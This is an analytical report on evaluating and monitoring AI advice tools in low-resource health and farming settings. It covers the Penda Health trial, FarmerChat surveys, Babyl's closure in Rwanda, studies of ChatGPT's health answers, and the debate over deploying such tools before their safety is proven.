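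The trial's plan assumed a failure rate of 2%, which is what Agweyu and colleagues found, although they say failures were rarer than they expected. The plan was too optimistic about the tool, which they hoped would halve that rate. To detect an odds ratio of 0.77, a trial would need roughly 45,000 patients, with the same allowances for dropouts and for similarities between patients of the same officer.

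Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and a patient who avoids an unnecessary antibiotic feels no different after two weeks. We cannot tell from the trial whether better treatment plans eventually improve health or whether, as in Kano, they mostly look better to people reading the notes.

### Farmers who cannot act on the advice

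Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, so a clinical officer who accepts a suggestion can usually carry it out, but farmers often can't act on the advice they get. In early 2025, 60 Decibels surveyed 800 farmers and 20 extension workers who used the five AIEP advisory services in Kenya and Bihar, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*.

Among the farmers who had not applied the advice they received, half said they could not get inputs such as seed or fertiliser, or could not afford to act. Collis and colleagues also report that 33% of all the farmers surveyed did not find the information easy to understand, and that this was more common among those with less schooling. The farmers surveyed were better educated than most smallholders, so the share of smallholders who would not find it easy to understand is probably higher.

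A farmer may trust a fertiliser recommendation completely but not buy the fertiliser because she has no money. This is not under-reliance on the advice, so coaching of the kind Penda used would not help her, and neither would a more accurate model. She needs credit, a cheaper option or a supplier within reach.

Satisfaction scores do not reveal this problem, because farmers can be grateful for a quick, free answer they cannot use. In the survey, farmers rated how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less gave an average score of 60, compared with 26 for digital farming services in Kenya generally and 40 in Bihar. Farmers who would not recommend the services complained most often that the information was incomplete or irrelevant.

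Suppose that 85% of a chatbot's answers are right, 67% of farmers understand them, and 60% of those who understand can afford to act. If these rates are independent, about 34 of every 100 questions lead to good advice that the farmer understands and can afford to follow. In this example, the operator could gain most by making the advice more affordable to follow, because that is the lowest of the three rates.

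| Improvement | Farmers acting on good advice, per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Every answer is right | 40 |
| 80% can afford to act instead of 60% | 46 |
| Every farmer understands the answer | 51 |

Perfecting the model helps least here, but accuracy still matters because it reduces the number of farmers who act on wrong advice. Making answers clearer is probably the cheapest improvement. A service could also ask what the farmer can spend before it recommends anything. The Kenyan farmer who could not afford a spray for fall armyworm might then have learned that she could crush the eggs and young caterpillars by hand, which takes time but no money.

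No one yet knows whether the advice raises harvests. When 60 Decibels (2025) interviewed FarmerChat's Kenyan users, 68% said that their way of farming had "very much improved", but the survey did not measure their harvests. Earlier research cited by Collis and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. In it, farming videos led more farmers to adopt new methods, and text messages had a modest effect at low cost. Several AIEP partners are preparing studies of yields and incomes. Those studies should also record whether each farmer understood the advice and could afford to follow it. Otherwise, if harvests do not improve, researchers will be unable to tell whether the cause was the chatbot, the farmer's distrust or the price of fertiliser.

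## Monitoring after launch

Babyl, a Rwandan health service, let people consult nurses and doctors by phone and used AI software to help sort patients by urgency. Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda* lists Babyl's impact as 2.8 million registered users, 4.5 million consultations between 2016 and 2023, a peak of 5,000 consultations a day and a 64% rise in the number of women registering. These figures show that many people wanted the service and could reach it, but they would have looked much the same if one patient in a hundred had received dangerous advice.

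### What operators count

Operators of farming and health software usually record users, questions, response times, ratings and complaints. People can rate a service highly and still not come back. Babyl's chief executive said that 98% of patients would recommend the service and use it again, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Rwanda's digital health revolution*. But *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) drew on group discussions with 40 people who had stopped using Babyl, and found that they had typically been happy with the treatment but too confused by the process to try again.

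Figures about care itself can also be ambiguous. CHW Central reports that referrals to health facilities fell by about 24% after Rwandan community health workers got a smartphone tool that guided them through symptom checks. The drop could mean that fewer people with colds were sent to a facility unnecessarily, or that some patients with early pneumonia were kept at home. The study behind the figure, *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases screening system* (2026), recommends close follow-up to catch patients who get worse.

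To find harm, an operator needs information that a usage log does not contain.

| What the operator needs to know | How to find out | Where researchers have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice was wrong | Experts review a random sample of answers | Audit of Penda Health's records, Kenya |
| What the user did | Phone calls, or records from before and after the advice | Survey of FarmerChat users, Kenya |
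| What happened to the crop or patient | Repeated calls, visits or laboratory tests | Penda's randomised trial |
| What would have happened otherwise | A comparison group without the software | Penda's randomised trial |

Reviewing answers gives the quickest results. In their audit of Penda's 2024 records, Agweyu and colleagues reviewed less than 2% of three months' visits and found 115 potentially harmful recommendations. Officers had at least partly adopted 67 of them. If those records were typical of the 36,670 visits in which officers used the tool, the tool made about 2,900 such recommendations in three months, and about 1,700 of them ended up in patients' notes.

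The doctors also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers. In some, the model treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Penda could correct a fault like that with one line in the model's instructions, but only after someone had noticed it.

### Why outcomes rarely reach the log

Results often come too late for anyone to link them to the advice. A farmer who asks about maize seed in March may have asked forty other questions by harvest.

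Operators also struggle to reach users for follow-up. Many users share a phone, and in the Babyl study women were more than twice as likely as men to share one. A follow-up call about contraception could therefore reach a patient's husband. Persistence helped in the Penda trial, where research assistants phoned patients every day until they answered and lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700. But the trial excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take such calls, and few services can afford a team of callers.

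Users can't report wrong advice if they don't know it was wrong. Someone else may notice, such as a nurse who sees the patient a week later, but she needs somewhere to report it. Rwandan clinic staff could not see Babyl's consultation records and got no feedback on its patients. Heads of health centres told researchers that it was unclear who was accountable when problems arose. The local agents who helped people use Babyl took the blame for faults they could not fix and had little support for passing complaints on.

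Following up with every user could cost more than the service itself. FarmerChat costs about $0.35 per farmer a year, so if a follow-up call costs $1, calling every farmer once would nearly quadruple the total. Calling a random 1% of its 1.6 million farmers would add only one cent per farmer and still mean 16,000 calls. Random selection matters because the farmers who answer a survey inside the app are mostly those who still use it.

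### What a record without harm can prove

In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events, including 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of them. The main analysis included 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the tool.

Suppose each visit carries the same small probability *p* that the software harms the patient. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

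(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 4,693 patients the bound is about 0.64 per 1,000, so the trial is compatible with any rate of harm from zero up to that bound. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 visits in three months of 2024. At the upper bound, using the tool at every visit would harm about 50 patients a quarter.

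The real upper bound is higher because outcomes for patients of the same officer are not independent. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this when planning the trial by multiplying the number of patients they needed by 1.5. Dividing the 4,693 patients by 1.5 gives an effective sample of about 3,100 and raises the bound to nearly 1 per 1,000. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool, compared with 29 in the other group. If any of those 61 patients were harmed, the true count would be above zero.

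The rule also works only if reviewers recognise every harm the software causes. If an officer misses a serious infection because AI Consult showed a green tick, and the patient dies, the death may look like the normal course of the illness. Comparing outcomes between the two groups avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what caused each event, but it is much less precise. In the trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 70% lower to 94% higher. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

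A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the sample is small. Follow-up reviews in the 2024 audit found no patient harmed by the 67 harmful recommendations that officers had adopted. By the same rule, up to about 4% of such recommendations could still injure someone. With 1,700 of them entering patients' notes every three months, up to about 70 people could be injured in that time. Penda has good reason to count bad recommendations, which are common enough to measure, and reduce them without waiting for injuries.

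If callers phoned 16,000 random FarmerChat users and found no crop lost to bad advice, the upper bound on such losses would be 0.19 per 1,000 farmers, or 300 among 1.6 million. That would be valuable evidence, provided the callers asked about losses and an agronomist checked the advice behind each reported loss.

### Changes after testing

The trial tested AI Consult with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The 2024 audit tested an earlier design, so the rate of harmful advice it found does not apply to the version in the trial. The trial's results appeared in June 2026, eleven months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and call their findings a "temporal benchmark".

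A supplier can improve a model on average but make it worse for one group of users, even if the operator has changed nothing. Suppose a new version diagnoses more accurately but states doses in milligrams instead of tablets. A hospital pharmacist would hardly notice, but a community health worker with a box of tablets might give the wrong number.

Each new version also restarts the count of visits without harm. At Penda's 2024 rate of use, six months brings about 73,000 visits, so a company that replaced its model twice a year could not get the upper bound on any version's rate of harm below about 41 per million visits, even if it followed up every patient perfectly. It therefore needs to test each new version before switching, for example by running both versions on the same 10,000 recent questions and having experts read only the answers that recommend different treatments. If the versions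 disagree on 3% of questions, the experts have 300 to review. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, but switching does not introduce those mistakes.

Small technical errors can also change who gets advice. During the trial, a temporary configuration error switched AI Consult on for some officers in the comparison group and affected 45 visits. The researchers noticed because they were checking for this kind of problem.

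Unchanged software can start making errors when conditions change. Fall armyworm reached Africa in 2016, and a classifier trained on African maize before then would have labelled its damage as something else. A government may ban a pesticide or change its first-choice malaria drug, and the operator has to notice the change before it can replace the outdated document.

Software that runs on the user's own device avoids sudden changes by a supplier but makes corrections harder to deliver. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet. If its documents contain a wrong dose, someone has to update every tablet. The assistant would also have to change before launch, because the developers tested it in English on a fast, expensive tablet, while its users speak Swahili and would probably have cheaper devices. Language models did all the scoring.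 The developers call the lack of a field study "the single most important gap".

### When the operator closes

Rwanda's government signed a ten-year partnership with Babyl in March 2020, and the service reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities. Its British parent company, Babylon Health, made a net loss of $221.4 million in 2022, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that two of Babylon's American companies filed for bankruptcy on 9 August 2023. A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped work around 7 September. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* attributes the halt to "system redesign", but the parent company's collapse a month earlier is the more likely cause.

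The health ministry held talks with Babyl about continuing the service and meanwhile told people to go to their nearest health facility. This was probably workable for most users. Babyl did not treat chronic diseases or children, so few of its patients can have been in the middle of long treatments. But those who needed further care had to explain their own history. Clinic staff interviewed before the closure had no access to Babyl's consultation records, although in 2020 the government had expected the platform to compile medical records for much of the population, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans*.

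Some patients probably got worse care afterwards. *The Medium Matters* compared 2,532 visits by phone and in person in Rwanda, using actors trained to pose as patients with malaria or a respiratory infection. Care by phone was better for respiratory infections and equally good for malaria. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, identifies the phone service as Babyl and reports that its patients also paid about 20% less for malaria and 40% less for respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses gave the care, so the result is weak evidence about Babyl's AI.

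Sending actors who pose as patients is a good way to monitor a health service because the researchers know the right treatment in advance and don't depend on real patients to notice mistakes. An operator could test a chatbot similarly by having local speakers phone it every week with questions that agronomists have already answered. These calls would catch errors in speech recognition and translation as well as in the advice, and a sudden drop in the score would reveal that the model had changed. They would not show what real callers do with the answers.

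Other services may close too. Nabiswa reports in *Africa's digital farming sector scrambles for funding as donor support shrinks* that industry leaders are looking for private investment to keep their services running. If a service closes, farmers can return to the advice they used before, unless the ministry has cut its extension staff in the meantime.

### Rwanda's silent trial

In a silent trial, a system runs on real cases but nobody giving or receiving care sees its output. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes one planned around 100 community health workers in two districts of Rwanda.

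1. The health worker records the consultation on a smartphone and treats the patient as usual.
2. Software transcribes the recording and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English.
3. The researchers remove the worker's decision and give the rest to GPT-4. The model decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a treatment plan.
4. Three Rwandan general practitioners read the transcript independently and agree on the right decision. The researchers compare it with the decisions of the worker and the model.
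5. The worker checks on the patient after five days and, if symptoms persist, again after 14. The doctors then reconsider whether a referral was right.

The follow-up in step 5 is the best feature of the design because it can show that a referral everyone thought unnecessary was right. The design also allows a direct comparison with the status quo, since the worker and the model are given the same cases. With 800 consultations, the trial should detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in referral decisions, but it might miss a smaller improvement that could still be worthwhile.

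In a silent trial, the health worker does not see the model's answers, so they can neither harm patients nor help them. If GPT-4 recognises severe malaria that the worker has missed, the child's care does not change. The model is limited to the questions the worker asked, whereas in real use it could prompt her to ask about a stiff neck. The trial also cannot show whether she would follow the model's advice, and getting staff to do so was the main difficulty at Penda's clinics.

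PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced results for September 2025, and the protocol projected them for late that year. In July 2026, PATH's *Large language models for health equity* still listed the protocol without results. A delay of this length is common in research and doesn't imply that the results are bad. But Rwanda is among the first countries expected to receive new AI tools in its clinics, and the trial's results would be more useful before those tools arrive.

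Funding for local studies is growing. In February 2026, Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation launched a $60 million fund for locally led evaluations of health AI in poorer countries, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity.

In the Kano study, a doctor treated every patient. This design costs more per patient than a silent trial, but it shows how health workers respond to the advice. Abaluck and colleagues also used laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to check the doctor, the health worker and the model.

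### Evaluating farm advice

*Beyond the model*, by Kpodo and colleagues, recommends evaluating farm advice at three levels. The model level covers factual accuracy and reasoning, the system level covers whether farmers find the service relevant and usable, and the process level covers governance, risk control and the role of human experts. The piece is on the site of IFPRI, a food policy institute within CGIAR, a global partnership of farm research centres.

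The framework helps find faults that accuracy tests miss. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, watched people use one of its apps and found that many tapped the words beside a button instead of the button. They also had trouble finding the weather, the prices and the language setting. A farmer who can't switch the app from English to Swahili can't use its Swahili answers, however accurate they are.

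The "outcome-oriented" measures that Kpodo and colleagues recommend are usability, access, trust, adoption and agency, reported separately for women and other groups. The framework includes no measure of harvests or losses. A service could therefore score well on every measure while giving bad advice, and high trust and adoption would make the damage worse.

Three randomised trials now under way will measure harvests or income. The trial in Kenya is registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), the one in Ethiopia as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), and the one in Nigeria as *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026).

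| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 | 317 | 240 |
| Farmers or households | 3,000 | About 2,600 | 1,680 |
| Service | FarmerChat | FarmerChat | A chatbot on the messaging app Telegram |
| Comparison group | No help installing the app | No introduction to the app | The same chatbot without information on risk |
| Harvests | Secondary outcome | Primary outcome | Primary outcome |
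| Planned end | March 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |

The Kenyan trial also shows some farmers a video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions, in villages with and without the app. Researchers can compare its four groups of 150 villages to see whether the app works better for people who have seen the video. In Ethiopia, some villages get only an extension agent trained on FarmerChat, while in others the agent also introduces farmers to it. Comparing these villages can show whether the software helps more when agents use it or when farmers use it themselves.

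The Nigerian trial tests whether farmers make better decisions about fertiliser when the chatbot describes a range of possible returns instead of a single estimate. Every farmer in the trial gets the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot's advice is better than none.

Even the two FarmerChat trials may miss rare disasters. The Ethiopian trial can detect a change of about 21% in average farm revenue. If bad advice wiped out the crop of one farmer in 100, average revenue would fall by about 1%, and a small benefit to the other 99 would offset that loss. Neither trial's registration lists harm as an outcome. The researchers could measure it with little extra work by asking each farmer whether she lost most of a crop that season and looking up what FarmerChat had told her. Among the roughly 1,700 farmers in the two Ethiopian groups that get the software or a trained agent, a loss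 rate of one in 100 would produce about 17 cases.

### Who answers for bad advice

In the Penda trial, clinical officers kept full responsibility for their patients' treatment, whatever AI Consult advised. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, had decided that the software fell outside its scope. One advantage of this arrangement is that the responsible person is a registered clinician whom the patient has met. But each officer sees only her own patients, so if the model recommends the same wrong dose at 16 clinics, only Penda is likely to notice the pattern, and only Penda or its supplier can correct the software.

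The trial had safeguards that ordinary use may lack. Researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. These requirements end with the trial, and because of the regulator's decision, no medical device rule replaces them. Monitoring can therefore weaken as the software reaches more patients.

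Rwanda's government had a contract with Babyl, but the heads of health centres did not know who was accountable. A future contract could require the operator to share its records with clinics, name someone to receive reports of harm, and hand over the records if it closes. The parties would have to sign it before the operator ran out of money, because a bankrupt company has little reason to help.

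Farmers who use a chatbot directly have no clinician to take responsibility for its advice. The Kenyan decision concerned a medical tool and does not settle who would be responsible for a farming one. In China, Doubao's small print left Wu to check the advice himself, and he lost his sesame. Even where the law allows a claim, a farmer would have to prove what the app told her, that she followed it correctly, and that the advice, not the weather, killed the crop. The operator has the conversation on its servers, while the farmer may have only dead plants and an empty bottle as evidence. An operator could make such cases easier to settle by letting farmers report losses in the same chat, storing the original answer and model version with each report, and sending an agronomist while the plants are still in the field.

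## What carries over to general-purpose assistants

Most field trials have tested purpose-built systems, but anyone with a smartphone can ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao the same questions, as Wu did about his sesame. The purpose-built systems often run on the same models as these assistants. AI Consult, for example, is GPT-4o with Penda's own additions. *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* (Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, 2026) contrasts an existing chatbot placed inside an agricultural extension app with one that developers build on local soil data, climate patterns and indigenous knowledge. Findings about a model's knowledge should apply to an assistant that runs on the same model, but findings about an operator's additions may not.

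### What a purpose-built system adds

| | Purpose-built system | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One sector and one group of users | Any question from anyone |
| Knowledge of the user's place | Local manuals, often weather and soil data | Whatever the user mentions or the app has stored |
| Content | Documents or answers that experts have checked | Training data and web searches |
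| Trained intermediary | Often a health worker or extension agent | Usually none |
| Follow-up | Possible through local staff, but rare | The company has the conversation but no staff nearby |

Curated content helps, though sometimes only a little. The Nigerian organisation HelpMum trained an open Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Nigerian doctors rated this model's answers 4.9% higher overall than the original model's. HelpMum was testing its own product, and a newer general-purpose model might close a gap that small without local training.

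Curation also covers common questions best. Digital Green's experts concentrated on the roughly 20% of question types that account for 70% of farmers' questions, according to Singh and colleagues. Their trained model matched the experts fairly well on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61%, but scored only 23% on the timing of vegetable harvests, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market. A farmer with an unusual question may therefore get little more from a purpose-built chatbot than from ChatGPT.

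An intermediary can add a check that neither an advisory tool nor a general-purpose assistant has on its own. Li and colleagues surveyed 36 Ghanaian farmers, who strongly agreed that they trusted AI-drafted advice more when they knew an extension officer had verified it. The survey didn't measure whether the officers caught mistakes.

### Who asks general-purpose assistants

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and these questions make up over 5% of its messages worldwide, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

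The most detailed data on poorer countries come from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who gave researchers their complete ChatGPT histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) reports that 55–64% of conversations in each country were personal, not for work or study. Its companion paper, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), reports that 60% of these users had asked about health at least once. Health made up 5% of conversations in Pakistan and 12% in Brazil. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about someone in their care, compared with 1% of men's, so some of the people a wrong answer could harm are children who never used the app.

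These users are not typical of people in low-resource settings. The researchers recruited them through a website for paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men. The sample leaves out people who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) also shows skewed use, with people aged 18 to 34 sending about 80% of messages. It sorts messages into broad topics such as writing and practical guidance, so it gives no figure for farming. Wu's case shows that some farmers rely on these assistants, but not how many.

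### What the developers say and test

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a source of help when a doctor is hard to reach. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which is mainly about the United States, reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. ChatGPT also has a health tab where users can upload their medical records. OpenAI says it keeps this information separate from other chats and does not train models on it. But Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) points out that the information has less legal protection there than with a health provider.

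Developers also tell their models to be careful. OpenAI's April 2025 guidelines called for models to give medical information but not definitive advice, and to refer users to a licensed professional. Anthropic described similar behaviour for its Claude models. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stated aims of OpenAI's guidelines included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Following a cautious referral is riskier for people who live far from a clinic than for those nearby, because someone a day's journey away may lose wages and still not see a doctor.

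OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using grading criteria written by doctors. It grades the model's replies, not what people do after reading them. OpenAI also helped run the first Penda study, but the tool it tested was for clinicians. In an outside test that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite, ChatGPT's health product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases.

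### ChatGPT's health answers in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini 3.1 Pro score ChatGPT's answers in 15,555 real health conversations on a scale from 1 (most dangerous) to 7. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk. About one conversation in five was high-risk, with the share ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. For questions about managing a known condition, the share was 40–48%.

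Some of the answers were dangerous. ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease, and suggested diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. It also recommended the highly toxic herbicide paraquat to an untrained user without mentioning protective equipment.

But the one-in-five figure is not an error rate. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that 56 lacked a proper referral or played down the problem's urgency. Leaving out a referral is a serious fault if a clinic is within reach, but the scoring does not account for what help the user could get. A language model also produced the scores, and the researchers did not track what happened to the users.

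An assistant with a long chat history could have an advantage over a purpose-built system because it may have years of details about the person. The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's answers took such details into account. For 5,657 conversations, they gave the judge a health profile drawn from the user's earlier chats, and the share rated high-risk rose from 29% to 45%. One answer recommended heavy weight training, which looked harmless until the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine.

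The judge's new instructions let it deduct a point for vulnerable users, which may explain part of the rise. But its separate scores for likelihood of harm, severity of harm and safeguards also worsened, and their criteria had not changed.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's medical advice. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They asked participants where they would seek care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. Those without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge.

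| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% for each model |

Participants without a chatbot had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those with one. Those with a chatbot chose the right place to seek care in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the comparison group. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication with the chatbot would have left many people with the wrong level of care.

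Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the user's opening message left out needed information in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. A locally built service would probably avoid that mistake, because its operator can enter the right number once for all users.

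The larger loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. If everything on their lists came from the chatbots, they dropped 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones. Like the health workers in Kano, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

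In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated some chatbots' medical answers clearly higher than others', while ten lay people rated all the chatbots favourably. One Oxford participant could check a model's suggested conditions without medical knowledge, by holding back a symptom and later testing the suggestions against it.

Standard tests did not predict these problems. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, but fewer than 20% of their users answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

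The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users. The setting also matters, because British adults can search good health websites in their own language, so a chatbot has to improve on a strong alternative. It might do better by comparison in a village with no clinic, as ChatGPT did for doctors in Lahore who scored poorly without it. But if a villager asks aloud in a second language, even less of the information would probably reach the model.

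### Patients with a chatbot at a Chinese hospital

For a month in 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a trial at a large public hospital in China, a middle-income country. The hospital offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot before their appointments. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits.

The chatbot's advice favoured tests over drugs. It attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction, with the share of patients who got a prescription falling by 4.6 percentage points from 87% and the share who had a test rising by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the researchers estimate much larger effects among those who did, including a 27-point fall in the share given a prescription.

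At Penda, by contrast, warnings to clinical officers barely changed antibiotic use. Patients may influence prescribing more than pop-up warnings do, at least when their doctor listens. The effect in China was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks, but they cannot tell how many of the missing prescriptions patients needed. Patients offered the chatbot were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. In China the doctor could still overrule the chatbot, but a patient with no doctor would get the same push away from medicines and towards tests, perhaps with no laboratory within reach.

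### Do better models solve the problem?

Suppose a share *e* of a model's answers are wrong and the user catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. The share of answers with an undetected error is

e(1 − d)

A better model lowers *e*, but users who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them, which lowers *d*. In the table, *e* falls from 5% to 1% and all users stop checking.

| Errors the user caught before | Undetected errors before | Undetected errors after |
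|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Even if users stop checking completely, they are better off as long as the error rate falls by a larger percentage than the share of errors they used to catch. Here it falls by 80%, so only users who had caught more than 80% of errors are worse off. A programmer who tests all her code might be one of them. A farmer who can't tell a safe herbicide from a fatal one caught almost no errors to begin with, so she gains the most per question.

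This is a strong argument for better models, but it concerns the risk per question. Total harm also depends on how many questions people ask and how much damage each error does. If a village where *d* is zero goes from 1,000 questions a year to 8,000, undetected errors rise from 50 to 80 even though the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. That may still be an improvement. If farmers would otherwise have taken the extra 7,000 questions to a dealer who is right 40% of the time, they would have received 4,200 wrong answers instead of 70.

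Riskier questions are more worrying, because without the advice, farmers might have done nothing. Suppose the village still asks 1,000 questions, but farmers trust the better model enough to ask about spraying whole fields, and the average loss per error rises from 100 yuan to 1,000. The expected loss doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 yuan, even though errors fall from 50 to ten.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. As a model improves, it stops recommending nonexistent products before it stops recommending real products for the wrong crop, so *d* can fall even if users check as carefully as before.

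How much *e* has fallen in real use is also uncertain. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. In India, it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, it rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. The share was lower with GPT-5.2, the newest version in the data, but the data include at most 282 conversations per country for that version.

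The scoring could explain part of the rise, because a conversation takes the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations are more likely to be rated high-risk. If 4% of answers are high-risk and errors are independent, a conversation with three answers has a 12% chance of containing one, and a conversation with six has a 22% chance. People may also have brought harder questions to models they trusted more. The data are still a reason not to assume that better test scores have made real conversations safer, though they do not show that newer models know less medicine.

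### What better models would fix

| Failure | What a better model can do |
|---|---|
| Invented or misremembered doses | Reduce them greatly |
| Misheard questions | Reduce them, with more local speech to train on |
| Missing symptoms or crop names | Ask for them, if the user can answer |
| Advice that ignores the user's history or location | Use details it already has or ask for them |
| Several suggestions, with the user left to choose | Give one clear next step |
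| Treatment the user can't buy | Suggest a cheaper one, if one exists |
| No record of what happened afterwards | Nothing, unless someone collects the outcomes |

A developer can make the first five changes for every user at once, an advantage over training thousands of extension agents. But even with good questions, a model still depends on what the user can see and measure. A mother without a thermometer can't report a temperature, and a farmer may not know which chemical is in an unlabelled bottle. A model also can't supply a missing laboratory, credit or transport to a hospital.

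### Releasing before proof

Those who want proof of safety before release argue that if users cannot notice errors, someone else needs to look for them first. Regulators require trials of new medicines for the same reason. Once everyone has a system, a comparison group is much harder to find, and a fault reaches every user at once. The evidence from poorer countries is also thin. Only four of 86 randomised trials of health AI from 2018 to 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). The Penda trial found no clear benefit to patients.

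The opposing view is that delaying deployment also harms people. AI safety reports do not count the child who dies because no one recognised pneumonia, or the harvest lost because the farmer had no advice. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates argues that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. Because doctors and extension agents are so scarce, requiring near-perfect safety could protect people from a flawed chatbot but leave them with worse advice or none.

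The Gates Foundation and OpenAI are acting on this view with Horizon 1000, their plan for 1,000 clinics. OpenAI puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa at about 5.6 million. The tools are meant to support staff rather than replace them, and will help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, according to GeekWire. EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* reports that Gates wants to make care up to twice as efficient and named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries after Rwanda.

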